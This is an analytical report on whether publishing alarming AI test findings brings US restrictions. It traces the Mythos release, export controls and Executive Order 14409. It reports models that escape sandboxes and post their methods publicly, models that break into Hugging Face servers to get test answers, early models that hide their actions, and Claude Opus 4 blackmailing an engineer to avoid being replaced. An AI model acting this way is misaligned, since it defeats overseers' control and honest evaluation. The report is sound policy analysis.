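# Does publicly reporting alarming AI model behavior invite or deter government restrictions?

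## What counts as an alarming report, and what can a government do about it?

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities and misbehavior, and they often publish what they find. People in industry and government disagree about whether publishing alarming findings leads officials to restrict the model, reassures them, or matters little compared with what the model can do.

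A company deciding whether to publish an alarming finding needs to know how publication would affect the chance of government restrictions. If publishing brings a restriction that the company could have avoided by staying silent, it loses sales, and its rivals will notice. If officials would have acted anyway because of the model's abilities, withholding the finding gains the company nothing and leaves everyone else less informed.

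The dispute intensified in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two models made by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Critics accused the company of helping to cause the ban. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) included a Financial Times word count, which found that about five of every 1,000 words published that year by Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. This difference in how the two companies talk is real, but it is weak evidence about why officials acted, because Anthropic was also in a long quarrel with the Pentagon at the time.

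### Four kinds of report

A capability report is a published finding that a model can do something dangerous. For example, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* on April 7, 2026, that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

A misbehavior report is a published finding that a model acted against its instructions or its developer's intent, usually in a test. For example, on July 20, OpenAI said it had paused a pre-release model that escaped its sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

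An incident report describes an event in which a model affected real systems or people outside the test it was meant for. OpenAI (2026) published one on July 21, disclosing that several of its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets, to get the solutions to a hacking test they were taking.

A third-party report comes from someone other than the developer, such as a rival, a customer or a government tester. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's tests, as Anthropic noted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

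The categories overlap. The British finding is also an incident report, and a model that posts to GitHub has acted on a real website. But they pose different problems for officials. A capability report concerns what anyone with access to the model could do with it, so the obvious response is to control access. The July intrusions happened during the companies' own testing, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. So did three further break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A rule about which customers may use a model would not have prevented any of them.

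### Publishing a finding and telling the government

Many findings about capabilities and misbehavior appear in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, abilities, failures and safeguards. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview on the day of the Glasswing announcement. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* gives its length as 244 pages. Some developers also publish risk reports, in which they make a broader case about how much danger their models pose and why they consider it acceptable.

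Incident posts come out faster and are less finished. OpenAI called its July 21 findings preliminary, and a week later added that the models had also used exposed credentials to get into accounts on four other services. Anthropic began checking its old test records on July 23, after reading OpenAI's post. It reviewed 141,006 test runs, tried to contact the three affected organizations on July 27, and published its findings on July 30.

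The public learns about private briefings only if someone mentions them. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Anthropic said it had briefed senior US officials on Mythos Preview before the April announcement, including some at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main civilian cyber defense agency. Digital Watch also mentions briefings in Britain.

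A company can publish its findings without briefing the government, and vice versa. Bloomberg's *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026) lists four separate steps Anthropic took: it withheld the model from the public, published a system card, briefed the government and worked with other companies to patch the flaws. An agency may also hear a description of a model without being able to test it. Two weeks after the launch, CISA still had no access to the model, although other agencies were already using it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

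Other people can alert the government too. Before Commerce acted in June, a US company warned senior officials that researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, according to press reports that the law firm Mayer Brown summarized in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). That warning would have reached officials even if Anthropic had stayed silent. The effect of publishing is therefore the difference between what officials do afterwards and what they would have done with what they were going to learn anyway.

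### From meetings to statutes

The mildest government response is to talk with the developer. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that White House officials were negotiating with Anthropic over using the model inside the federal government nine days after the Mythos announcement. Amodei met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that month. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* reported that the administration was also trying to keep the model from more private users. A meeting after an alarming report may therefore be about buying the model, limiting access to it, or both.

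A government's next option is to ask a developer to delay or narrow a release. On June 26 a different developer announced that it had previewed its new models for the government and, at the government's request, would release them first to a small group of partners. Mayer Brown quoted the company as calling this a "short-term step". A request has no legal force, but a company that refuses one will have to deal with the same officials again.

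Instead of making one-off requests, a government can set up a standing arrangement for voluntary early access. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, directed agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government up to 30 days with certain models before other trusted partners receive them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI already had similar agreements with the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It also points out the weakness of any such scheme, which is that developers can decline to take part. Public pledges are at about the same level of intervention. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the administration's AI task force met six companies that had signed an AI accord and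 set a deadline for external auditing.

Commerce can privately send one company a binding letter, called an "is-informed" letter, saying that it needs a license before it exports a named item. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* in Just Security describes these letters as fairly routine for chips and chipmaking equipment traded with China, where they often come before broader public restrictions. A general license requirement is stronger because it applies to every company with the same kind of item. Mayer Brown suggested that Commerce could impose one for AI by publishing technical thresholds for the models that concern it.

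A statute is the hardest response to obtain and to undo, because only Congress can pass or repeal it. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service listed pending proposals that included a bill to require evaluation of certain models before deployment and a discussion draft on transparency and security testing for the most capable models.

The government can also act as a customer. On February 27, 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the defense secretary moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), this followed a months-long dispute over how the Pentagon could use the company's models. The dispute did not involve an alarming report, so it could also explain later government actions against Anthropic that might otherwise be attributed to one.

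### What an executive order can and cannot do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president, mostly to the agencies the president runs. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) explains that an order has the force of law only where it rests on a power the president has under Article II of the Constitution or by delegation from Congress. A president can use one to make agencies build a testing program, meet a deadline or use their existing powers in a new way, but not to create a licensing system with no legal basis. Courts can review an order, and a later president can usually revoke it. Trump revoked the previous administration's main AI order, from October 2023, on the day he took office in January 2025.

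Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), shows how little protection an order may give a company. Its section on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. But under its general provisions, agencies keep all the authority that other laws give them, and nobody gains a right to enforce the order in court. Commerce could therefore impose a license requirement under export law ten days later without violating the order's text.

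### How an export control works

An export control requires a government license before an item can go to foreign countries or foreign nationals. Congress gave the Commerce Department the power to impose these controls in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the regulations. The bureau keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology. It can also require a license for an unlisted item because of who will receive it or what they will use it for, as it does when it sends an is-informed letter.

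The procedure is fast and largely private. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the June letter to Anthropic and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. Commerce can loosen a requirement just as informally. In a second letter on June 26, it waived the license requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of named organizations and their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

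Sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign person counts as an export even if it happens inside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Deemed exports*, calls this a "deemed export". The regulations treat it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, since someone who has learned how a technology works can take the knowledge home. Suppose a Texas chipmaker needs a license to send a certain design to China. Under the test in the bureau's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, it also needs a license to show the design to a Chinese engineer who works in its Texas office on a temporary visa. It doesn't need one to show the design to a colleague with a green card, because permanent residents are exempt.

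An AI company would therefore have to know the nationality and immigration status of every user, including its own staff, so blocking foreign internet addresses is not enough. Anthropic said it could not do that at short notice and switched both models off for everyone worldwide, although the rule was about foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the rule the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

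Whether typing a question into a model counts as an export is disputed. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, argues that it probably does not. The user sees only the model's answer, never its code or its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. In three advisory opinions dated 2009 to 2014, the bureau said that remote use of software was not an export. Mayer Brown also noted that Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau did not already have it.

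Commerce could reply that access to a model may in time amount to a transfer of the technology, because foreign developers can ask it huge numbers of questions and train their own models on the answers, a technique called distillation. It could also reply that the answers themselves might count as controlled technology if they contain what someone needs to build a cyberweapon, a reading that Lawfare, a site on national security law, considered arguable. The second argument seems stronger, but it applies only to particular dangerous answers, and the June letter covered entire models.

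### Three comparisons for judging cause

A restriction that follows a report may have had another cause. Officials' own explanations are limited evidence. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) cites a senior official who blamed the company's reaction to the government's concerns, but an official in a public fight with a company has reasons to blame it. Three comparisons give better evidence.

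One comparison is with similar models whose developers published nothing alarming. If the government treats them the same way, the models' abilities are the more likely cause. Anthropic made a version of this comparison in June, in a statement that Lawfare quoted, when it said the ability at issue was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If that is true, ability alone cannot explain why Commerce singled out Anthropic, though Anthropic was hardly a neutral judge. But officials asked the developer that narrowed its launch on June 26 for limits after a private preview, which suggests that the model's abilities prompted the request.

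It also helps to compare what followed similar reports from other companies or under other governments. OpenAI and Anthropic published their incident reports nine days apart, in the same country and under the same administration. This is about as close to a controlled test as this subject offers, but it is still not very close. OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown software flaw to reach the internet, whereas Anthropic's had found a connection that someone had left open by mistake, and only Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon.

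The remaining comparison is between what officials knew before and after publication. If a company had already briefed them, they could have learned little from the published report, and any effect it had must have come through other readers, such as journalists, legislators, rivals and foreign governments. At least some officials knew about Mythos Preview before publication, since Anthropic's April announcement mentioned its continuing talks with them.

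## Why might a report bring restrictions, and why might it prevent them?

Officials who read an alarming report learn that a model is dangerous, and also that its developer looked for the danger and was willing to disclose it. They may react mostly to the danger or mostly to the developer's candor. A report could bring or prevent restrictions through several mechanisms, which have different implications for whom officials restrict, how soon, and whether a rival with a similar model escapes restriction.

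### How a report can lead to restrictions

The simplest explanation for why a report might bring restrictions is that officials learn something from it. A developer usually knows its model better than any agency, and its test results may give officials a new reason to act. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes a private briefing at which Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former UN weapons inspector, presented White House officials with a box of test tubes holding the ingredients of a potential pandemic agent. A chatbot had given him the recipe. His firm had worked with AI developers on such risks since February 2023, according to *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande* (2023). If officials respond to the evidence itself, they should treat equally capable models alike, and publication should change little after a full briefing.

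A report also ties the danger to a named model and company. An agency can identify whom to write to from a system card, but not from general worry about AI and hacking. This matters most for tools like the is-informed letter, which goes to a single company. If restrictions depend on having a named target, the company that published should face restrictions that equally capable competitors don't.

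Publication may also work by drawing attention. The political scientist Thomas Birkland studies focusing events, which suddenly push an issue up the political agenda. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) defines a potential focusing event as one that is rare and harmful, affects a particular community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at the same time. His examples include the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Birkland builds on the work of John Kingdon, who argued that policy changes when a recognized problem, an available solution and a favorable political climate come together, usually for a short time. An event can get a problem recognized, but it cannot provide the solution or the political climate, so Birkland warns that it may not change policy.

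Most alarming AI reports fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event badly. The main players in a dispute cannot control a focusing event or plan one to gain an advantage, whereas a developer chooses when to publish a system card. A test staged in an imaginary company also harms nobody. An incident report about a real break-in fits better. But Birkland also argues that large events become symbols, which each side interprets to suit itself, and a striking test result might become a symbol even if it isn't a focusing event. Either way, one would expect a burst of hearings and statements soon after publication, with people using the report to promote proposals they already favored.

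Officials who want to restrict a company can also quote it. A developer that has called its model too dangerous to release will find it hard to argue later that a restriction is unnecessary. If such statements make restrictions more likely, officials should use the company's own phrases to justify them, and companies that describe similar abilities more mildly should face fewer restrictions. The quotations alone would be weak evidence, because officials who had decided on other grounds would use them too.

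### How a report can prevent them

When a company finds a problem, publishes it and explains what it did about it, officials have some reason to think the problem is under control. Their response would then depend more on the safeguards than on how alarming the problem is. They would probably leave the company alone if its report includes a credible fix, and step in if there is no fix or if an outsider shows that the fix fails.

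Trust would take longer to build. An agency that has repeatedly received accurate bad news from a company has some reason to believe the company's good news too. The benefit should appear in a later dispute, when officials call the company before they act, or accept its word that it has fixed a flaw. If officials give a company with a long record of disclosure no more benefit of the doubt than a secretive one, trust has little effect.

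Early warning can also make a restriction less necessary, because agencies and software makers can fix weaknesses before the model spreads. This benefit depends on how much notice they get, so a private briefing should work as well as a published report, and we would expect restrictions to be more common when a model's behavior takes them by surprise.

Finally, a company can propose a remedy along with the problem, and officials short of time or expertise may adopt it. The report then leads to a rule, but a milder one than officials might have written themselves. Anyone who only counted new rules would conclude that reporting had invited regulation. The better test is whether the rule resembles what the company asked for. Critics can describe this as a company writing rules in its own favor.

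### When self-regulation can head off a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) formalized part of this argument in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, which models when companies can avoid a pollution law by cutting pollution first. Campaigning for a law takes time and money, so people will accept voluntary cuts somewhat smaller than the law would require.

The working-paper version, by Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), sets this out as a game in three stages. Companies first choose an amount of voluntary cleanup, v. Consumers see it and decide whether to pay a fixed cost, f, to organize and enter politics. If they do, both sides spend money on lobbying, and the government may require further cleanup. The companies then produce and sell their goods. Consumers stay out of politics if

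S(v) ≥ L(v) − f

where S(v) is how well off they are with the voluntary cleanup alone, and L(v) is how well off they would be after lobbying for more, counting what they spend on lobbying but not the cost of getting organized. Companies will offer v only if it leaves them with more profit than doing nothing and fighting.

Companies can pre-empt a law with voluntary measures only if the threat of the law is credible but not overwhelming. As a simplified example, suppose a law would be worth 10 to the public and a campaign to win it would cost 4. If companies volunteer measures worth 6, the law would add only 4, so a campaign is no longer worthwhile. If a campaign would cost 12, nobody would start one, and companies have no reason to volunteer anything. If it would cost only 1, companies would have to volunteer measures worth 9 to prevent it, and they may prefer to risk the law.

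Maxwell and colleagues' evidence comes from an American disclosure rule. From 1987, factories had to report their releases of hundreds of toxic chemicals, and the government first published the figures in June 1989. Releases of 17 of these chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, though no regulation required it. Maxwell and colleagues used membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that releases per dollar of output were lower in states where more people belonged to such groups. They had no figures from before 1987, so they could not tell how much of the fall was due to disclosure.

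In the pollution case, publishing the figures made it easier for the public to learn about the problem, which raised the threat of legislation, while the cleanup lowered it. By analogy, an AI company's alarming finding makes restrictions more likely and its safeguards make them less likely, so a report containing both could raise or lower the chance of restrictions overall.

The number of companies taking part also matters. A company that restrains itself bears the whole burden, while its competitors share the benefit of avoiding a law, so the model predicts less pre-emption when companies act separately. In the experiments in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, fairly modest voluntary environmental programs made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek tough rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. One AI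 developer's safety policy should therefore protect it less than an industry-wide promise would.

The model fits AI imperfectly. It assumes that voluntary restraint is binding, but an AI company can rewrite its safety policy. It also assumes that rules are hard to get, but the Commerce Department can restrict an AI model by sending a letter. Self-restraint may therefore do little to protect a company, though companies may still try it. According to PPC Land (2026), Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations predicted in June 2026 that leading American labs would join the government's voluntary testing, if only to forestall more invasive rules.

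### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

An early test of these ideas came in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text, and declined to release the full version. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use such models to generate misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. OpenAI released a small version immediately and larger ones in stages, so that people could study each one's effects. OpenAI also asked governments to monitor the spread and effects of AI more systematically.

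Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, submitted testimony for two House committee hearings that June, but GPT-2 was probably not the main reason he was invited. The Intelligence Committee's hearing was about manipulated media, and Associated Press' *‘Deepfakes,’ manipulated videos under scrutiny by House committee* (2019) noted that a fake video of Mark Zuckerberg had spread the day before. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2019), Clark told that committee that large-scale regulation might be worth considering later, but that better information should come first. Two weeks later, in a second *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2019), he asked the science committee for the equivalent of a public weather forecasting service for AI and supported more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology to measure AI systems.

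OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model nine months after first announcing it, and the US government never restricted it. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported that extremist groups could adapt the model to produce propaganda, but that the company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

OpenAI gave officials time to prepare and suggested what they might do, so both of those mechanisms fit. Its caution probably did not prevent a restriction, because there is little sign that anyone in government was considering one. In the pollution model's terms, OpenAI had no law to pre-empt, and its stated aim was to start a discussion among researchers about what to publish. GPT-2 was also a weak model by later standards, and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

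### From voluntary promises to a reporting duty

By 2023, binding rules were a real possibility. On July 21, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made voluntary commitments at the White House. The commitments, recorded in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), included security testing before release, sharing information about risks with governments, and publicly reporting what models could and could not do. Anthropic said in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* that it had advocated for the commitments as well as joining them.

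If the companies hoped to prevent government action, they failed. In the same document, the White House announced that it was preparing an executive order and would pursue legislation. Jeff Zients, the president's chief of staff, told NPR in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2023) that "we do need legislation". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) noted that the commitments would last until regulations covered the same issues. Eight more companies joined in September, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as a "bridge to government action".

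Meanwhile, companies were supplying evidence. Four days after the July ceremony, Dario Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that AI could help unskilled people develop biological weapons. Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) described concern in both parties. On October 30, President Biden signed the executive order, which required companies to hand over test results for a list of dangers that began with biological weapons. The testimony may have influenced the order's content, but it cannot explain why there was an order, since the administration was already drafting one.

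Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Commerce Department to require companies developing the most powerful models to report their training plans, how they protected the models' weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do harmful things. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The section did not give the department the power to block releases.

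The duty looked much like the July promises made compulsory, as one would expect if officials had adopted the companies' own remedy. It also applied to every model above the computing threshold, whether or not the developer had published anything alarming, so no company could have avoided it by keeping quiet.

Trump ended the duty when he revoked the order in January 2025. His administration called the requirements "unnecessarily burdensome", according to PPC Land. The party in power had changed, but the models had become more capable in the meantime and companies had kept publishing test results.

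### Anthropic's warnings in 2025

Anthropic argued for testing AI models before deployment, even though the government wanted fewer rules. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Warns White House*, the company supported this argument in a submission to the White House science office by reporting that its tests had found Claude 3.7 Sonnet improving at tasks relevant to biological weapons.

In May 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 described a test in which the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company. Testers gave it emails indicating that the company would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer stopped the replacement. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails indicated that the new model shared its values.

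No federal restriction on Opus 4 followed. In a New York Times essay in June, Amodei described the blackmail test, opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, and called for a federal transparency standard. The Senate dropped the ban on July 1, but many state officials had also opposed it, so the essay's effect is impossible to isolate. Later that month, the administration released an AI Action Plan that called for removing regulations that hindered the industry, PPC Land noted. The blackmail test fits Birkland's account of a symbol better than his definition of an event because the story was easy to repeat and had no victims.

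In October, Clark, by then Anthropic's head of policy, published a short essay arguing that too many people were pretending that AI posed no threat, according to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025). David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as quoted in eWeek's *White House and Anthropic Clash Over AI Regulation*. Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. Clark called the criticism perplexing. On October 21 Amodei published a reply to what he called "inaccurate claims", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025). He pointed out that Anthropic had praised the Action Plan and was offering Claude across the federal government for $1.

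Sacks used the company's words against it as a reason to ignore its warnings, not to restrict its models. Officials can thus discount an alarming report altogether, which neither side of the argument predicts. The episode also counts against the idea that disclosure builds trust, at least with officials who already suspect the company's motives.

On November 13 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out most of the work in an espionage campaign against about 30 organizations. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, immediately accused the company of regulatory capture, as others had before. The House Homeland Security Committee asked Amodei to testify. But the administration did not change course, and on December 11 Trump signed an order intended to protect AI companies from a patchwork of state laws, as PPC Land reported. The espionage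 campaign was much closer to a focusing event than the blackmail test had been, because it involved real intruders, a foreign adversary and a named American model. It drew the attention that Birkland's theory predicts, but in a political climate hostile to regulation it did not lead to a federal restriction on Claude that year.

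## Did the Mythos report lead to the June 2026 executive order?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 eight weeks later. The administration had responded to earlier alarming reports with indifference or suspicion. This report may have changed its mind, but so may Anthropic's other actions at about the same time, which were building a model with new abilities, telling officials about it privately and declining to sell it to the public.

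### What Anthropic published on April 7

Anthropic supported its claim of thousands of serious software flaws with examples that software makers had already fixed. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

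The system card contains the test results. On CyberGym, a benchmark in which models try to reproduce known flaws in real open-source software, Mythos Preview scored 0.83 and Anthropic's previous best model scored 0.67. Outside testers found that Mythos Preview could complete a simulated corporate network attack that would take an expert more than ten hours, which no other frontier model had done. But the simulated network lacked many of the defenses that real ones have. The model failed to complete a simulated attack on industrial systems, and it could not find a new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

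Anthropic decided not to make the model generally available. Under Project Glasswing, it gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organizations, so they could find and fix flaws in important software. It promised them up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic noted in a footnote to the system card that its safety policy did not require it to withhold the model. The decision probably alarmed people at least as much as the test scores, since companies rarely withhold their best product. By May 22, Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws, so the April claim was not exaggerated.

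The system card also reported misbehavior. In one test, a simulated user told an early version of the model to try to escape its sandbox and message the researcher in charge. The model succeeded, and the researcher found out from an unexpected email. Without being asked, the model then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites. It never reached the computers that held its weights, so it had not fully escaped Anthropic's control.

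Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during its staff's use of the model, nearly all with early versions. In rare cases, those versions tried to hide what they had done. The company nevertheless called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, meaning the one that most reliably behaved as intended, but said it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk. It reasoned that a more capable model does more damage when it goes wrong, and that people supervise it less closely. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day, rated the overall risk from misaligned behavior as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

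### What officials did before they could have read it

Officials began to act before the announcement. *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (Varghese, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had held a call a week earlier with Amodei, Altman, and the heads of Alphabet, Microsoft and two cybersecurity companies. Vance and Bessent asked how secure the companies' models were and how to respond to cyberattacks.

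Accounts of the call differ. *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*, a Wall Street Journal article reposted on the website Sarkari Forms, describes an April call on which Vance warned that models like Mythos could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants. A White House briefing had helped alarm Vance, and the call started the administration's response. The Journal includes Elon Musk among the participants, but CNBC's list does not. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* places the call in the same week as news that unauthorized users had gained access to Mythos, which suggests it took place after the announcement. There may have been two calls, or one outlet may have the date wrong. The date matters because a call before April 7 cannot have been a response to publication.

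Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met with the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs at the Treasury on April 7 itself, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). They wanted the banks to prepare for Mythos and similar models that might follow. Many of the executives were already in Washington for another meeting, which made it easier to gather them at short notice. Even so, officials could hardly have read the system card and organized the meeting in one day, so they were almost certainly acting on what they had learned in private.

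Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reported that Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, confirmed the meeting on Fox News. Bloomberg quoted Hassett as also telling the network that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic's system card presents the decision as the company's own. Both accounts may be true, but Hassett's suggests that officials were involved in the launch, or at least wanted people to think so.

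Publication reached people the private briefings may have missed. Canada's central bank met with the country's major banks about Mythos that Friday, and the Bank of England planned a similar meeting. In Washington, Bessent publicly called the model "very powerful".

### A month of drafting

By late April, White House officials were describing possible new oversight to executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The New York Times made the plans public on May 4, as Bloomberg's *White House Weighs AI Working Group, Model Testing, NYT Reports* (2026) noted. They included government review of new models and a working group on AI. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* pointed out that Trump's officials had mocked review before release when the Biden administration favored it.

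The next day, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the leading developers were cooperating with the White House partly to avoid "more draconian steps". The pollution model in the previous section describes the same bargain.

For a few days in May, the government seemed ready to demand more. On May 6 Hassett said the White House was studying an order under which companies would release new models only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Developers would then need government approval before releasing a model. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, put out a more general statement that night.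 Others read it as a rebuke because Wiles wrote that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

Officials also disagreed about who should be in charge. Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) report in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* that Bessent thought Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was responding too slowly to the threat to banks and infrastructure. The Commerce Department wanted to keep its leading role in testing models, but the intelligence agencies wanted to take over that role.

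The resulting draft, which Gizmodo printed in full in *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, was much milder than drug approval. Developers could volunteer to give the government access to their most capable models up to 90 days before other trusted partners received them. On May 20, Mitchell (2026), in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns*, reported that the draft put off deciding what to do if the government found a model dangerous.

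The White House invited the heads of the largest AI companies to a signing on May 21, then canceled it about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air. Trump told reporters that parts of the order might get in the way of America's lead over China. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, who had stepped down as the White House AI adviser in March, called the president that morning. Sacks reportedly argued that a voluntary review could become a license in practice. Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies both build advanced models, made similar calls, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support for the voluntary system.

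That same week, however, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had signed a letter urging the president to test and approve powerful models before release. Trump signed the order on June 2, without a ceremony.

### What section 3 of the order provides

Section 3, which covers frontier models, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), and CISA 60 days to set up two things in consultation with other offices.

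One is a classified set of tests of how well a model can carry out or defend against cyberattacks. The agencies choose a threshold, and a model that exceeds it becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director has the final say on which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) drew attention to the choice of an intelligence agency for this role instead of a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Because the tests are classified, outsiders cannot check whether the NSA applies the threshold evenly.

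The other is a voluntary framework for developers. Under the Federal Register text, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets the definition. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who will receive it next.

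The 30 days come before the release to those partners, not before the public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to selected security companies on October 1 and to everyone in November. The government could have it from September 1 and help choose the companies. Section 3 would not let the government stop the November release.

Section 3 ends by disclaiming mandatory licensing for developing or releasing models. It sets no penalty for a developer that stays out of the framework. Like the May draft, it does not specify what should happen when the government finds a model too dangerous to release. The text alone does not show how the agencies ran the framework in practice.

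The order's design looks a lot like Project Glasswing. In both, a developer temporarily keeps a powerful model from the public while giving selected defenders access. Anthropic chose its own partners in April, whereas officials help choose them under the order. Anthropic had also suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and public agencies might eventually run such work, but the administration gave it to the Treasury and the security agencies.

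### The case that Mythos was the trigger

Most accounts of the order begin with Mythos. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, traces the order's origins to the model. Binkley and O'Brien (2026), in *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*, connect the push for vetting to growing alarm among banks and other institutions about AI's ability to find software flaws, and include the April bank meeting in that account.

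The order's wording fits this account more closely than a general interest in AI policy would explain. Vance had worried about small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, and Section 2 directs CISA to help "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. It also directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with industry to find software flaws and distribute fixes, an obvious response to a model that finds flaws faster than people can repair them.

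The White House fact sheet from the day of the signing, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not mention Mythos. It presents the order as a continuation of earlier policy, including a national cyber strategy from March, before Mythos was announced. This is some evidence that the administration might have issued some kind of cyber order anyway. But it was also fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's supply-chain label, and had little reason to give the company credit.

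### Publication or the model itself?

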